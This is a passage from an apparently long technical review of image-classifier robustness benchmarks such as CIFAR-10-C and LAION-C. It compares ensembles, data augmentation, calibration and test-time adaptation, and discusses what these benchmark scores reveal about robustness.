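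Some of NoisyMix's lead over AugMix probably comes from training on noise, which overlaps with the test corruptions. Erichson and colleagues acknowledge this for ImageNet-C and also report averages without the three noise types. On ImageNet-C, NoisyMix leads AugMix by 4.0 points over all fifteen corruptions, but by only 1.9 points over the twelve that aren't noise. Its 2.4-point lead on CIFAR-10-C might shrink similarly if the noise types were excluded.

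### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, and lists each model's clean accuracy, architecture and any use of extra training data. In August 2025 it had 23 entries. These seven are the most useful for judging ensembles:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of pruned networks | 96.56% | 92.78% |
| Single NoisyMix network | 96.73% | 92.78% |
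| Single pruned network with AugMix | 96.66% | 90.94% |
| Ensemble of pruned binary networks | 95.09% | 90.15% |
| Single ResNeXt with AugMix | 95.83% | 89.09% |
| Single pruned binary network with AugMix | 94.87% | 88.32% |
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 73.46% |

(Binary networks store each weight as one of two values, which saves a lot of memory.)

An ensemble and a single network tie for first place in the table, 19.3 points above the ordinary network. Both ensembles come from Diffenderfer and colleagues, and each beats the matching single network by about 1.8 points, less than a tenth of that 19.3-point gap.

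Even 1.8 points may overstate what ensembling adds, because half of the leading ensemble's members trained on Gaussian noise. Diffenderfer and colleagues also report a slightly sparser single network that reached 91.24%, which would reduce the gap to about 1.5 points.

One RobustBench entry, which scored 85.04%, trained on Gaussian noise and carries a warning that this is one of the test corruptions. The two models tied for first place have no such warning, although both used noise in training and so had some exposure to the kind of corruption in the test.

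The newest entries on that list date from 2022, so 92.78% may not be the highest score possible in 2026. Judging by results on CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class version of the benchmark, pretraining on large image collections is one way to exceed that score. The best pruned ensemble reached 71.3% on CIFAR-100-C and a NoisyMix WideResNet reached 71.9%, while the single pretrained vision transformer in the July 2026 comparison of implicit ensembles averaged 75.8%.

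### Whether the two gains add up

If ensembling removes a fixed share of the remaining errors, it would add less to a network already trained for corruption, because that network makes fewer errors. Carter and colleagues' ensemble removed about 8% of the errors on corrupted images. The same reduction would still lower an AugMix WideResNet's 11.2% error by 0.9 points, about half the gain for an ordinary network.

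The leading pruned ensemble reached 92.75% accuracy, making about 17% fewer errors than Diffenderfer and colleagues' single network at 91.24%, though the ensemble's noise-trained members probably account for part of the difference. If averaging removed 8% of a NoisyMix network's errors, accuracy would rise from 92.8% to about 93.4%. This is a guess, because the August 2025 leaderboard has no ensemble of NoisyMix networks.

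The share might not stay fixed, though. AugMix trains each network to keep its predictions steady when an image changes. If that also makes separately trained networks agree more on corrupted images, averaging will have less variance to remove. Training several AugMix networks from different seeds and comparing their averaged predictions with those of a single network, on both clean and corrupted images, would test this.

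The published experiments don't quite measure how much accuracy ensembling adds to models already trained for corruption. Hendrycks and colleagues combined AugMix with deep ensembles on ImageNet-C, but to study calibration. They found that calibration error stayed almost level as the corruption became more severe, even though the networks made more mistakes. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) reports 89.49% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for a four-member BatchEnsemble trained with AugMix, but doesn't list a single AugMix network for comparison. The two single networks from Hendrycks and colleagues on RobustBench scored 88.82% and 89.09%, so the gain looks small, but their architectures differ from the BatchEnsemble's. BatchEnsemble is also a weak test of ensembling because its members can end up nearly identical.

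### Averaging networks that are already underconfident

Wen and colleagues found that ensembles of networks trained with Mixup were more accurate on clean images but worse calibrated than ensembles trained without it. They had expected ensembling and data augmentation to complement each other. They used a large WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the result was the same for deep ensembles, BatchEnsemble and Monte Carlo dropout.

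The explanation starts with what averaging does to confidence. No member gives any class a higher probability than it gives its own top class, so

$$\max_k \bar p_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \max_k p_k^{(i)}$$

Averaging the members' predicted probabilities gives an ensemble whose confidence is never higher than the members' average confidence, and is lower whenever they don't all share a top class. This helps ordinary networks, which are usually overconfident. Mixup also lowers confidence, because it trains the network on labels such as 70% cat and 30% dog. If the members are already underconfident, averaging makes the ensemble even more so.

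Suppose networks trained with Mixup are right on 90% of images with an average confidence of 85%. Averaging their predictions might raise accuracy to 92% but lower confidence to 82%, doubling the gap between the two from 5 points to 10. Wen and colleagues call this compounding under-confidence. They found the same problem with label smoothing, which moves some of the probability in every training label from the true class to the others.

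#### A correction for each class

Their remedy, CAMixup, applies Mixup only to classes where the model is overconfident. After each pass through the training data, they compare each class's accuracy with its average confidence on 2,500 held-out images. A class gets Mixup in the next pass unless its accuracy is higher than its confidence.

Cats and dogs received Mixup in more than 80% of the passes, and cars and ships in fewer than 10%. For BatchEnsemble, this cut the calibration error on clean images to less than a fifth of what it was with ordinary Mixup. Accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points.

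Mixup and ensembling each lower a network's confidence, and together they can make it underconfident, mostly on clean images. On CIFAR-10-C, networks tend to become overconfident as the corruption gets worse, so the combined reduction does no harm. Wen and colleagues found that Mixup ensembles stayed well calibrated there and were more accurate than ensembles without Mixup.

They also added both forms of Mixup to the AugMix BatchEnsemble. Each row averages three runs.

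| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 97.36% | 1.02% | 89.49% | 2.6% |
| AugMix and Mixup | 97.52% | 1.71% | 90.05% | 2.8% |
| AugMix and CAMixup | 97.47% | 0.45% | 89.81% | 2.4% |

(The paper's introduction gives the last figure as 2.3%.) CAMixup more than halves the calibration error on clean images but has much less effect on corrupted ones, where all three versions are within 0.6 points of each other in accuracy and 0.4 in calibration error. Ordinary Mixup made calibration on the corrupted images slightly worse, perhaps because AugMix had already removed most of the overconfidence that Mixup would have offset. But on CIFAR-100-C, adding Mixup reduced the AugMix ensemble's calibration error from 7.1% to 4.8%.

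It isn't settled whether combining AugMix with Mixup helps. Hendrycks and colleagues found that combining them in a single WideResNet raised its error on corrupted images from 11.2% to 13.3%. They suspect that some blended images look like a class that doesn't match their label. Wen and colleagues and Erichson and colleagues both got gains from their own combinations, so the result seems to depend on how the methods are combined.

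#### The same effect with little training data

Rahaman and Thiery reached a similar conclusion in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (NeurIPS 2021). They trained 30 ResNet-18s on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and averaged their predictions. The ensemble was less confident than its members, which worsened calibration because the members were already underconfident.

Averaging also worsened calibration on larger datasets. For networks trained with Mixup on all of CIFAR-10, with Monte Carlo dropout applied, the calibration error was 6.55% for the individual models and 7.59% for their average. On CIFAR-100, averaging raised the error from 4.92% to 9.05%.

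Their remedy is to average first and apply temperature scaling afterwards, with a single temperature $\tau$ for the averaged probabilities:

$$p^*_k \propto \bar p_k^{\,1/\tau}$$

A temperature below 1 raises confidence and one above 1 lowers it. Calibrating each member before averaging makes the ensemble underconfident again. When training data were scarce, averaging before calibrating could halve the calibration error of a standard deep ensemble.

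This remedy is simpler than CAMixup, but it has the same weakness as temperature scaling on corrupted images. Rahaman and Thiery found that overconfidence increased as test images became less similar to the training images, regardless of how much Mixup was used. Raising an ensemble's confidence to calibrate it on clean images could therefore make it overconfident on noisy ones.

Single networks can also become more accurate while their uncertainty estimates get worse. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared methods of adversarial training, which trains a network to withstand small distortions chosen to fool it. Several methods made networks more accurate under attack but made their uncertainty estimates less useful for identifying wrong predictions.

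### Adapting to the test images

Test-time adaptation changes a trained network using the test images themselves, without their labels. The simplest version relies on batch normalisation, a step inside many networks that keeps each feature in a steady range:

$$\hat g = \gamma\, \frac{g - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $g$ is the value of a feature, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are its mean and variance, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers. A network normally stores $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from training and reuses them on every test image. Corruption makes these stored values wrong. For instance, if low contrast halves a feature's spread, the later layers receive a signal half as strong as in training. Recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from a batch of low-contrast images restores the feature's usual spread.

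In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (August 2026), Guha Majumdar and Saha tried this on the ordinary WideResNet from RobustBench, with batches of 200 images. They also tested TENT, which recomputes the statistics and then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ after each batch to make the predictions more confident.

| Severity | No adaptation | Recomputed statistics | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
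| 1 | 86.90% | 90.37% | 90.87% |
| 2 | 81.34% | 88.33% | 89.12% |
| 3 | 74.92% | 86.50% | 87.55% |
| 4 | 67.64% | 83.38% | 84.79% |
| 5 | 56.49% | 79.56% | 81.42% |

Recomputing the statistics added 12.2 points on average and TENT added 13.3. Recomputing needs only one network and no retraining, and its gain is about six times what an ensemble of ordinary networks usually adds. It helped most against noise, raising accuracy by 26 points, compared with 14 for blur, 7 for digital damage and less than 5 for weather. Under impulse noise at severity 5, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 63.7%.

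Each method lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. These were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the network was already at least 90% accurate. The largest reported loss was 1.1 points.

Adaptation, like the gate in the leading ensemble, relies on seeing a group of test images together, which CIFAR-10-C easily provides. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a July 2026 survey, calls dependence on batch size unrealistic at test time and describes an alternative, MixNorm, which estimates the statistics for each image and refines them with a running average from earlier images.

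#### Adaptation with ensembles

Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, combined recomputed batch normalization statistics with ensembles of ten networks. On CIFAR-10-C, with batches of 500 images, the combination worked better than either method alone, and its Brier score hardly changed as the corruption became more severe.

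Batches of 100 were nearly as good. Nado and colleagues could also compute the statistics once for each type and severity of corruption and reuse them with only a slight loss. Even when a batch contained as many as 19 types of corruption, recomputed statistics worked better than the stored ones.

It makes sense that combining the methods helps, because they address different problems. Recomputing the statistics corrects a shift that affects every member, which averaging can't do. Averaging then removes some of the variation between seeds. But the main CIFAR-10-C comparison is a box plot of Brier scores, so it doesn't show how many points of accuracy the ensemble still adds after adaptation.

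Nado and colleagues give exact accuracies for ImageNetV2, a set of newly collected photographs. Recomputing the statistics was a mistake on this set because the images aren't corrupted and the stored values still suited them.

| Model | Accuracy, stored statistics | Accuracy, recomputed | ECE, stored | ECE, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ResNet-50 | 62.02% | 58.32% | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| Ensemble of ten | 65.50% | 62.08% | 0.020 | 0.026 |

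The ensemble's accuracy advantage was 3.5 points with stored statistics and 3.8 with recomputed ones, so ensembling and recomputing affected accuracy almost independently on these images. Recomputing improved calibration for the single network but made it slightly worse for the ensemble. Nado and colleagues found on ImageNet-C that recomputed statistics lower a network's confidence, so this may be another case of two methods each reducing confidence when one was enough.

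Performance also fell when they applied adaptation to a network pretrained on 300 million images. They suggest that the network's stored statistics already reflected many kinds of image corruption, and that statistics from a small test batch were a poor replacement.

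## What a CIFAR-10-C score says about robustness

Most people who read CIFAR-10-C scores want to know whether a classifier will cope with the damage found in real photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that better scores on ImageNet-C, the larger version of the benchmark, "should indicate general robustness gains, as the corruptions are diverse and numerous". Later work only partly supports this.

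### The case for a fixed test

A fixed set of corruptions makes it harder for researchers to pick the ones that suit their method, which was one of Hendrycks and Dietterich's reasons for publishing theirs. Each corrupted image also has a clean counterpart, so any drop in accuracy must come from the corruption. Collections of real photographs seldom allow such a direct comparison, because the time, camera and location often all change at once, as Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Many Faces of Robustness*.

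The test takes little compute because it runs an existing network on small images without retraining it. Its results are also reproducible. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained a WideResNet with the settings from the AugMix paper and generated the corrupted images themselves. They got an error of 27.0% with ordinary training and 11.1% with AugMix, compared with 26.9% and 11.2% in the AugMix paper.

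### Augmentations that resemble the corruptions

Researchers who follow the benchmark's rules remove the test corruptions from their training augmentations. Mintun and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because a permitted augmentation can look much like a forbidden corruption. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with various simple augmentations and tested them on motion blur, which none had seen. Geometric augmentations helped a lot, but colour augmentations didn't help at all. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaying shifted copies produces something like a blur.

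To measure such similarities, they described each transformation $t$ by its average effect on the last hidden layer $\hat f$ of an ordinary network:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \Big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c\big[f(c)\big] \Big\|$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is a sample of 100,000 alterations that the method might produce and the expectation is over random versions of the corruption. They used the minimum because a network needs few similar examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

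They then built 512 augmentation methods from the nine basic operations in AugMix. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between a method's distance from the corruption and the error on it was above 0.6, but brightness showed little correlation. Methods that came closer to a corruption therefore usually gave fewer errors on it. For example, solarising inserts bright pixels, as impulse noise does, and methods that included it were closer to impulse noise.

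#### Ten unfamiliar corruptions

If resemblance explains part of the gains on CIFAR-10-C, those gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept ten that were far from the originals by a related measure. They set the severities so that the new set would be about as hard as the old one for an ordinary network, and they settled on the selection method before looking at results for any augmentation.

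| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on new corruptions | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.0% | 27.1% | – |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 80% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 70% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 33% |

(AutoAugment applies combinations of operations found by an automated search, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the image. The paper prints a rise of 5.9 points for AugMix, but its own figures give 4.9.)

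AugMix kept most of its improvement on the new corruptions, so its gain on CIFAR-10-C was real but overstated. Patch Gaussian is more worrying. It beat AutoAugment on the original corruptions but lost to it on the new ones, and its remaining advantage over ordinary training comes entirely from one new type of noise. Mintun and colleagues admit that this noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise, and that their distance measure may have missed the similarity. Over the other nine corruptions, Patch Gaussian's average error is 25.5%, compared with 25.4% for the ordinary network. On a corruption that imitates the colour fringes a lens can produce, Patch Gaussian raised the error from 42.9% to 59.5%.

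CIFAR-10-C includes four extra corruption types, which Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning. Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the standard fifteen to show whether a method works on unfamiliar corruptions. They recommend holding back some dissimilar corruption types for the final test, as with any other data.

This objection applies less to ordinary deep ensembles, since their members train without noise or elaborate augmentation. Mintun and colleagues also tested five ImageNet models whose robustness didn't come mainly from augmentation. Three had fewer errors on the new ImageNet corruptions than on the old ones, and the other two had at most 1.1 points more. The two-point gain from averaging ordinary networks therefore probably doesn't come from a resemblance between training augmentations and test corruptions. The objection applies more to the record-setting ensemble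 of pruned networks, because half of its members trained with Gaussian noise and the other half with AugMix. Testing it on the ten new corruptions would show how much of its lead remains.

### From artificial damage to real photographs

Taori and colleagues asked whether robustness to artificial corruptions predicts robustness to new photographs. For the models in their collection with special training or extra data, they calculated effective robustness on corrupted ImageNet images and on ImageNetV2, the newly collected test set. The two measures had a correlation of 0.24, so each explained only about 6% of the variation in the other. Several models were well above the trend on corruptions but on or near it for new photographs.

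Effective robustness to Gaussian blur or brightness alone correlated more strongly with effective robustness on new photographs than the average over all corruptions did. But training on either corruption didn't make networks much more robust to new photographs, so the correlation may not be causal.

ImageNetV2 is arguably a poor test of the benefits of resisting noise and blur. Its images come from repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure, and there is no reason to expect many of them to be corrupted. Handling noise better would therefore do little to raise a network's accuracy on them.

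#### Drawings, blurry photographs and shopfronts

Hendrycks and colleagues replied with several new test sets. One contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys and embroideries. The table compares errors on these renditions with errors on ordinary photographs of the same classes.

| ResNet-50 training | Error on photographs | Error on renditions |
|---|---|---|
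| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Pretraining on ten times the labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |

DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through an image-processing network and altering the network's internal calculations. Combined with AugMix, it cut the error on renditions by 10.7 points without improving accuracy on photographs, so better photograph accuracy can't explain the gain. Taori and colleagues analysed the same combination and found effective robustness of 11.2 points on renditions. The two groups agree that methods developed on artificial images can help with some natural shifts.

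The most direct evidence about camera faults comes from 1,000 blurry photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues collected from Flickr. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, and that DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest error. This is encouraging, but it covers only blur. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a gain as small as an ensemble's would also be hard to confirm.

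Results were different on Google Street View shopfronts. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on recent North American pictures from a new camera system, then tested them on pictures from an older camera, a different year or a different country. The augmentation methods all performed about equally well. Error rates roughly doubled on French shopfronts whatever the method, presumably because the buildings and signs look different. The methods also differed little on pictures from the older camera, although an older camera isn't necessarily faulty.

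To explain the conflicting results, Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains on artificial corruptions should carry over to real damage that looks similar, but may not carry over to anything else. This fits the results on blurry photographs and French shopfronts well. It fits the results on renditions less obviously, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that varied augmentation makes networks rely less on texture, which differs between a photograph and a drawing.

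Ensembles gain accuracy on new photographs, as Abe and colleagues showed with CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10, but only by about as much as their clean accuracy predicts. Those tests provide little evidence about real noise or blur, so an ensemble could still have some effective robustness to a dirty lens even if it has none to new, clear pictures.

#### Larger images

A method can also help much less on large images than on small ones. In Mintun and colleagues' experiments, AugMix removed 59% of the errors on CIFAR-10-C but only 15% on ImageNet-C, where the error fell from 58.1% to 49.2%. Patch Gaussian's error on ImageNet-C was almost the same, at 49.3%, although it was 5.9 points higher than AugMix's on CIFAR-10-C. Both methods reduced error on both benchmarks, but the size of the gains carried over much less well. Image size may not be the main reason, because the networks differed and ImageNet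 has a hundred times as many classes.

### What the mean hides

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur with their real-world frequencies. If $P(c)$ is the frequency of corruption $c$ and $A_c$ is accuracy under it, this is

$$\sum_c P(c)\, A_c$$

The usual CIFAR-10-C score gives all fifteen corruption types the same weight. This is convenient, but images from a car's camera probably show motion blur more often than the effect of frosted glass. When one classifier is better on some corruptions and worse on others, the choice of weights can change which one scores higher.

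Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, give an example. Their classifier divides an image into regions, scores each region for concepts that people can understand, and adds up the evidence to reach a prediction. They compared it with Label-Free-CBM, an older classifier that scores concepts for the image as a whole. These are some of the errors on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over severities:

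| Corruption | Region-based classifier | Label-Free-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 45.9% | 62.8% |
| Shot noise | 43.2% | 55.2% |
| Glass blur | 51.6% | 63.4% |
| Fog | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| Snow | 35.2% | 29.1% |
| Brightness | 24.0% | 17.4% |
| Pixelation | 48.4% | 40.7% |
| Mean of all fifteen | 35.8% | 39.3% |

The region-based classifier is 3.5 points better on average and makes fewer errors on eleven of the fifteen corruption types, but it is 6 to 8 points worse on snow, brightness and pixelation. Eisenberg and colleagues therefore ask readers to treat the results as supplementary evidence "rather than a single global robustness claim".

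The new classifier does worse than the older one on three of the 15 corruptions, which make up a fifth of the standard average. If those three made up more than about 47% of someone's images, with the other twelve equally common among the rest, the older classifier would be the better choice.

Ensembles can have the same problem. The mixed ensemble of pruned networks, for example, did better than its AugMix member on noise but worse on contrast and fog.

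### Different tests under the same name

Two papers that report "accuracy on CIFAR-10-C" may have measured different things, because papers use different sets of corruptions. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 corruption types, while RobustBench uses the standard 15. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses all 19. Eisenberg and colleagues list errors for 15, but their plot of accuracy against severity covers only five, including Gaussian blur, one of the extra corruptions outside the standard 15.

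Using 19 corruption types instead of 15 hardly changes the balance between families, because the four extra types add one to each, but it can still change the mean. If a network scored 10 points higher on the extra types than on the other fifteen, including them would raise its average by 2.1 points, about as much as an ensemble usually adds.

Selecting a smaller set of corruptions can make far more difference. Eisenberg and colleagues plot five corruptions, and their classifier doesn't lose to Label-Free-CBM on any of them. Four of the five also appear in their table, and its average advantage on those four is 9.2 points, compared with 3.5 over all fifteen in the table. They identify the plot as a subset and publish the full table, so readers can check.

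The mixed ensemble of pruned networks shows how much the choice of corruptions could distort comparisons between ensemble papers. Its ungated ResNet-18 version beat a single AugMix member by an average of 6.6 points on the three noise types and by a little under one point on the other twelve corruptions. The ensemble would look several times as useful in a paper that tested only noise as in one that left noise out.

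Results also depend on the severity chosen. Sakai and colleagues' deep ensemble removed about three times as large a share of errors at severity 1 as at severity 5, so a reader would learn almost nothing from comparing its severity-1 result with another paper's severity-5 score.

#### Corrupted images in the training set

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, changed the test more fundamentally by including corrupted images in the training data. They ran separate experiments on defocus blur, glass blur and contrast. Each training set had 5,000 images, of which 10% came from CIFAR-10-C, and each test set had 5,000 images, of which 90% were corrupted. The experiments therefore tested how the networks handled a change in how common a corruption was.

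That is a legitimate problem to study, and Slavutsky and Blei describe the set-up openly. All the methods they compare use the same network architecture, so the comparison can be fair. But the scores are weak evidence of how the methods handle unfamiliar corruption. Mintun and colleagues' experiment with impulse noise suggests that 10% is far more than a network needs to learn a particular kind of corruption. CIFAR-10-C also consists of altered CIFAR-10 test images, so a network could see the same picture in training and testing unless the two sets use different photographs.

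Comparing an ensemble with a single network from the same paper is much safer than comparing ensembles across papers, because both models are trained on the same data and tested on the same corruptions at the same severities. A gain in points may still depend on which corruptions the paper chose, but it won't be caused by differences between two tests.

### Current use and proposed successors

In 2026, researchers still use CIFAR-10-C as a quick check on new methods, especially ones meant to produce trustworthy probabilities. In a typical experiment from October, Mahfoozi and colleagues changed the attention mechanism of a small transformer so that it also estimates its own uncertainty, trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images, and tested it on the corrupted ones without retraining.

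Mahfoozi and colleagues' version was the most accurate of the five methods at every severity, but its lead over the ordinary transformer shrank from 4.4 points on clean images to 2.1 at severity 1 and 1.1 at severity 5. Only part of the accuracy advantage therefore survived the shift, although they describe it as preserved. The improvement in calibration held up better. At severity 5, the model's calibration error was 0.160, compared with 0.209 for the ordinary transformer. Its accuracy on clean images was 75.9%, about the same as that of Carter and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 on corrupted images, which is another reason not to compare scores across papers.

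Some researchers now choose corruptions that suit a particular field. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) used CIFAR-10 to test whether their method detects unfamiliar images, but measured the effects of corruption with MedMNIST-C, a collection of corrupted medical images. On pictures of blood cells, accuracy fell considerably as the corruption grew more severe, but uncertainty rose only slightly under the older methods in the comparison, several of which rely on disagreement among ensemble members. A result like this is more useful to a hospital than a CIFAR-10-C score, though it may not apply outside medicine.

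#### Models that have already seen the damage

CIFAR-10-C tests robustness to unfamiliar corruption only if the model was trained on clean images. CIFAR-10's training images are roughly clean, but many current models are trained on huge collections of images from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found images resembling all four families of corruption in ImageNet-C. A model trained on such images may do well on CIFAR-10-C because its training data included similar corruption. Its accuracy is still useful to anyone who just needs correct labels, but it isn't evidence that the model would cope with new kinds of corruption.

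Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web:

- mosaics that rebuild the picture from other small pictures
- digital glitches that shift strips of the image and its colours
- bent vertical lines in place of the original detail
- overlapping geometric shapes
- stickers cut from other images
- a checkerboard of lighter and darker squares

LAION-C has 16 broad classes with 273 photographs each. Each distortion has five intensities, which gives about 131,000 distorted images. Li and colleagues used a standard distance between image features and found that LAION-C was about 70 from the web images, while ImageNet-C was about 40. LAION-C also separates models that look similar on older benchmarks. Among nine models pretrained on web data, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other common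 tests of unfamiliar images.

Li and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that its difficulty is evidence that the distortions are new. They set the highest intensities so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than chance, which partly explains the low scores. A picture can also be hard to recognise simply because too little of it remains visible.

In a laboratory test with 19 people, the best models matched or beat the best human observers. People outperformed networks in earlier studies of this kind, but human performance may no longer be a useful upper target.

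LAION-C sacrifices realism for novelty by using corruptions that cameras rarely produce, such as mosaics and stickers. A good score on it is therefore weaker evidence of robustness to rain, poor focus or a cheap sensor than a good score on ImageNet-C. Most CIFAR-10-C studies use small ensembles trained only on CIFAR-10. Noise and blur are still largely unfamiliar to these ensembles, so CIFAR-10-C still works as intended for them. Comparing such an ensemble with a model pretrained on web images is a problem, because the corruptions may be new only to the ensemble.
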